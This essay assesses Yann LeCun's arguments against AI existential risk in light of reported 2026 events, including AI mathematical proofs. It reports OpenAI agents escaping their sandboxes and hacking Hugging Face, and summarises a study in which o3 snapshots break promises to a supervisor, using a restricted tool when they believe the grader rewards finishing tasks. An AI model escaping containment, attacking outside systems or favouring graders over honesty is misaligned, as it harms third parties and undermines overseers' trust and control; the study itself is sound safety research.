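In his April exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, LeCun argued that humanity already had experience controlling entities more capable than any individual. He pointed to corporations and said that corporate law aligns their behaviour with the common good. He had made a similar argument in 2019, when he described laws as extra terms in the objectives of people and companies.

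Yudkowsky doubted that corporations were superhuman in the relevant way. He wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. He said that a large group with spears can overwhelm one person, but that groups add up poorly on hard mental tasks, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large crowd advised by four strong players. One reader objected that much economic work, such as building electric cars, is more like the battle than the chess game, because more people can do more things at once. Both points seem right. A corporation has superhuman capacity for work, but its best ideas still come from human minds, and regulators with similar minds can usually follow what it is doing. They might not be able to follow what a superintelligent AI is doing.

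The record of corporate law is also mixed. Critics of LeCun's argument cited the East India Company, which raised armies and conquered a large part of the Indian subcontinent. Russell made the same point with fossil-fuel companies in 2019. LeCun had claimed that an existential threat has to be "explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. LeCun saw these as problems of law and economics that had little to do with AI, and conceded that the control of corporations and governments "occasionally fails". He considered those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. This makes his argument strange, because it models the control of superintelligence on a system that he thought might itself end in disaster.

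Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, published the April exchange and dismissed LeCun's position as "Obvious Nonsense". He took LeCun to be claiming that corporate law meant superintelligent AI posed no risk, and accused him of arguing in bad faith. When a commenter objected that LeCun had not said the risk was zero, Mowshowitz cited LeCun's answer to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun had told Tegmark that until someone had a half-credible design they were "discussing the sex of angels", and that the worst outcome was that "we won't deploy them".

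The commenter agreed that this remark implied too low an estimate of the risk, but offered a fairer reading of LeCun's overall view, which is that people will see the threat coming and stop. This view allows for a threat, and it gives LeCun reason to support tests for dangerous abilities and institutions that can halt a project. On this reading, corporate law is a side issue, and the main disagreement is about how much warning there will be and whether a company like Meta would stop in time. Some of LeCun's other posts support this reading. He wrote that alignment would be "manageable" and easier than many people claimed, which implies that he sees a problem to solve. But his remark that dangerous systems would have to be "specifically designed" that way fits this reading poorly.

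### The harm of warnings

LeCun also argued that the warnings were hurting people. In April he accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering and frightening the young. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* describes messages from an online group that campaigns for a pause, in which people wrote of "months of grief" and of trouble sleeping and eating. LeCun and François Chollet, another well-known AI researcher, blamed apocalyptic warnings for this distress. Time reported that LeCun also compared existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult". In 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he called warnings of an AI job apocalypse destructive and said that AI was no different in kind from earlier technological revolutions.

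The distress is real, but it is not evidence of whether the warnings are true. News of an approaching asteroid would depress people too, and astronomers would still have to report it. LeCun replied that this asteroid did not exist. If he was right, the suffering was pointless, but his other arguments have to establish that. Yudkowsky answered more personally, pointing out that LeCun held a senior post at a company whose products had contributed to many cases of teenage depression. Yudkowsky admitted that this would not excuse his own conduct.

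Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, made a better version of the complaint when she told Heaven that people worried about extinction had put "an infinite cost on that outcome", which made it impossible to discuss any other. If an outcome is infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every ordinary harm, and no evidence short of certainty can change the result. The criticism applies to anyone who reasons this way, but not to someone who thinks extinction has a substantial probability, because a finite harm is then enough to justify concern.

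### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, at a Munk Debate in Toronto, LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. He and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, debated Bengio and Tegmark. About 67% of the audience supported the motion beforehand and about 64% afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains support, but a three-point shift in one audience is weak evidence of whose arguments were better.

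Byrnes, who favoured the motion, thought the speakers had often talked past one another. LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. In Byrnes's analogy, an outsider can say that fires rarely spread through modern cities, but a fire chief has to take the risk very seriously because the fire department's work is what stops them from spreading.

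The speakers also kept raising questions outside the motion, such as when dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. The motion set no date, and Byrnes remarked that a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would still count as an existential threat. The speakers also turned to policy, but a person can believe in the threat and still oppose a ban on large training runs, as Byrnes did. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracted from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that this assumed the motion was false, since a real danger of extinction would deserve attention even if that left less for other problems.

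LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. As Byrnes understood them, LeCun thought that research like his own might produce human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, and that its designers would keep it under control. Mitchell expected LeCun's research programme to fail as well, and saw no prospect of dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. Her view implied that LeCun's safe design would never be tested. But if LeCun was right about the technology, Mitchell's main reason for dismissing the threat was wrong, and the case against the motion depended on his ability to make human-level AI safe.

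## How the claims of 2023 stand against the evidence of 2026

Nobody has yet built a human-level version of LeCun's objective-driven AI, so his main answer to the danger remains untested. But there is now evidence on his 2023 claims about language models, how engineers would cope with failures, and the AI industry. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), which he founded to develop the world models that his design relies on.

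### Language models and mathematics

In 2023, LeCun argued that LLMs understood little, could not plan and would not reach human-level AI however large they grew. His view was much the same in the first half of 2026. In April he said these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called AI tools powerful but "still not very good at reasoning". At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he granted that LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding, but described them as a way to spread knowledge rather than generate it.

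That description soon became hard to defend. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlighted a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her. She found the paper horribly written, but told him that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result, on quantum computing, was the opposite of what most specialists had expected.

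On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, refers to "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for LLMs that dates from 2021.

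These proofs are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot plan, because each step of a long argument has to contribute to a conclusion that may be thousands of steps away. Models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

LeCun has made a partial concession. In Seoul on 12 October, six days after OpenAI's release, he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported the remark in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The exception is large because people have long treated mathematics and programming as tests of reasoning. According to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, LeCun explained it by saying that predicting the next word works well where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics.

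This explanation seems weak because nobody could have predicted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A better one is probably that computers can check proofs and run programs, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of reliably graded attempts. Most other tasks can't be graded this reliably. LeCun's point that success in mathematics may not carry over to everything else would therefore still stand, but this would not show that LLMs are unable to plan.

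Today's systems are only partly the LLMs LeCun had in mind. They still produce text one piece at a time, but developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Models also write out long chains of reasoning and work as agents, using software tools and acting over many steps without a person directing each one. LeCun can fairly say that enlarging the models of 2023 would not have been enough, though it is harder for him to say that LLMs were the wrong place to start.

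### Driving and housework

LeCun's remaining evidence is mostly about physical tasks. In Seoul he said that no robot could do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that there were still no "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions. He had used nearly the same tests in 2023, along with Moravec's paradox, so he did not invent them to explain away the mathematics.

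Driverless cars have improved a lot but have not reached level five, which was LeCun's test. Waymo carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, but a level five car would not be limited to certain cities.

Household robots are further behind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he still unloads his own dishwasher, though he believes that a runaway acceleration of AI has already begun.

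LeCun is therefore right that AI does not match people in every domain. That may not be very reassuring, because a system doesn't need to handle physical objects to break into computers or help design its successor.

### The Hugging Face hack

LeCun expected harm from AI to appear first on a small scale, where engineers could notice and fix it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, acting without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The hack was one of a string of incidents involving rogue agents.

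In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said the AI agents involved in the incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and thought that many AI laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible.

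Aaronson drew the opposite lesson. He wrote that twenty years ago, even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that they should be alarmed by agents that escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, and by AI that solved the great open problems of mathematics. Both have now happened, and he has no patience with people who still ask for a further sign.

A badly designed sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company. If they were simply pursuing their task, as LeCun says, they resemble Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which also does exactly what its owner asked. LeCun's explanation therefore supports the argument from instrumental convergence more than it rebuts it. It is also hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2023 that people were "not stupid enough" to give power to systems they had not tested in sandboxes, since the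 sandbox that failed belonged to one of the world's leading laboratories.

The hack fits his forecast in one respect, because it was a limited failure that people noticed and could learn from. It is less clear whether they will correct the fault, given several incidents in a short time. The hack also counts against his view that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. OpenAI had meant to confine these agents, so the harm to an outside company apparently did not come from a customer using a finished product.

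### Aims that nobody designed

LeCun also claimed in 2023 that an AI would have to be "specifically designed" to want to take over. The best recent evidence on unintended aims concerns something much milder than a desire to take over. Reinforcement learning relies on a grader, usually an automated process, to score a model's attempts. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

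Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research, took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They then tested each snapshot as follows:

1. They wrote fake news articles, textbooks and academic papers about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants.
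2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and the leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on the reverse.
3. They had both copies promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then gave them a task that required it.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A large gap means that the model's honesty depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

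The researchers give the results in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026):

| Snapshot of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In separate tests of coding style, the model also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the researchers set users against OpenAI's leadership, without the grader. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general. To check the method, the researchers measured a different model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

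The results are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Breaking a promise about a tool is also very different from seeking power. But LeCun's claim was about where bad aims come from, and nobody at OpenAI designed the model to side with its grader against the company's leadership. He could reply that the designers built this aim in by rewarding it. But then "designed" would cover aims that designers neither intended nor noticed, and the claim would no longer be reassuring.

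A stronger reply for LeCun is that the study tests LLMs, not his own design. A system with explicit objectives does not need to guess what a grader will reward. However, the cost functions in his design do much the same job as a grader. If those functions are flawed, the system will pursue a flawed objective because its designers built it to minimise them.

He also relies more on the safety of LLMs than he did in 2023, when he agreed with critics who called them unsafe. In Seoul, according to Park, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. The study gives some reason to doubt this, because a model might learn from fine-tuning only what graders reward, and behave differently when it detects no sign of grading.

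### Competition and the calls for a slowdown

LeCun's most successful forecast was that OpenAI's lead would not last. Anthropic and Google now offer models about as strong as OpenAI's, and the best open models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. The gap is wider when counting the stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released.

French Tech Journal reports that LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, argued vehemently for the open release of Llama 2 and won. Meta has since become more secretive, however, and Chinese laboratories now make the best open models. Open models' lag of a few months also weakens LeCun's point about off switches. If one company locks away a model it finds dangerous, anyone may soon be able to download a similar one.

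In the 2023 livestream, Ng predicted that laboratories would not voluntarily slow down while competing. Three years later, some of the people running them asked to slow down together. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes a plan from Dario Amodei of Anthropic for coordination between companies, democratic governments and eventually authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported "pacing", meaning progress that is still rapid but slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

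Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". That lets outsiders watch the two companies but does not by itself slow them down. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further, with a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November.

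So far Ng has been right that competing laboratories do not stop voluntarily. But Bengio also seems to have been right in 2023 to suspect that many people inside the companies would welcome rules that applied to everyone.

### What LeCun says now

LeCun's view of the danger has barely changed. He told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to the rogue agents. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. His reasons were that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear.

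The first reason does not address concerns about later systems. The second is a real argument against a hard takeoff, but gradual progress can still outpace institutions. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and says the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. As Axios points out, such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so it is weak evidence of the true risk. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could be certain enough not to worry at all.

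LeCun still accuses his opponents of obscurantism, but over a different issue. In 2023 he applied the word to delaying research. In June 2026 he called people who would block LLMs as dangerous "medieval obscurantist", and criticised the US government for keeping Anthropic's most advanced models from foreigners. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to Kitson.

In November he also accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that governments would outlaw open models. He was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or recall a model after its public release, which is true whatever Amodei's motives were. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes LeCun comparing a ban on open models to the Ottomans "banning the printing press for Arabic". He limits the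 Ottoman ban to Arabic, which brings his account closer to what some historians believe, though nobody has found the ban itself. Anthropic says that it never sought to prohibit open models.

### Motives on both sides

In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "fear-mongering" and attempting "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (Love, 2023) reports that he feared a handful of companies would end up controlling AI. His suspicion is reasonable, because rules that a rich company can afford may ruin a small one, and Hubinger's warning came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

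LeCun's accounts of why people warn of extinction do not fit together well. In May 2026, he told Axios to ignore the heads of AI companies because they had a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. By October he was calling their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", and Amodei "completely deluded". But someone who is deluded believes what he says, so he is unlikely to be lobbying cynically. A vested interest also doesn't explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, or of Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew more than 110 million views after he accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

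LeCun's opponents could make a similar charge against him. In 2023 he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict rules on them. But he says much the same now that Meta no longer pays him, which counts against the charge. French Tech Journal reports that he left partly because Meta had drawn his research group into short-term goals and there was talk of restricting what it could publish.

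The test is incomplete because LeCun now has a financial interest in his view of LLMs. His company, AMI Labs, raised about a billion dollars to pursue world models, and it will look like a better investment if people believe LLMs are a dead end. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that LeCun was raising this money while warning that rival laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion". However, LeCun held his view for years before he founded the company, so the view probably led to the business rather than the reverse.

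People with less to gain share some of LeCun's doubts. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who now works at a French public research institute, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). He attributes much of the alarm to naive 25-year-olds, many of whom, he says, are not really engineers. That description hardly fits Hinton or Bengio, and the backgrounds of the people raising the alarm are a poor guide to the size of the risk, as is LeCun's shareholding.
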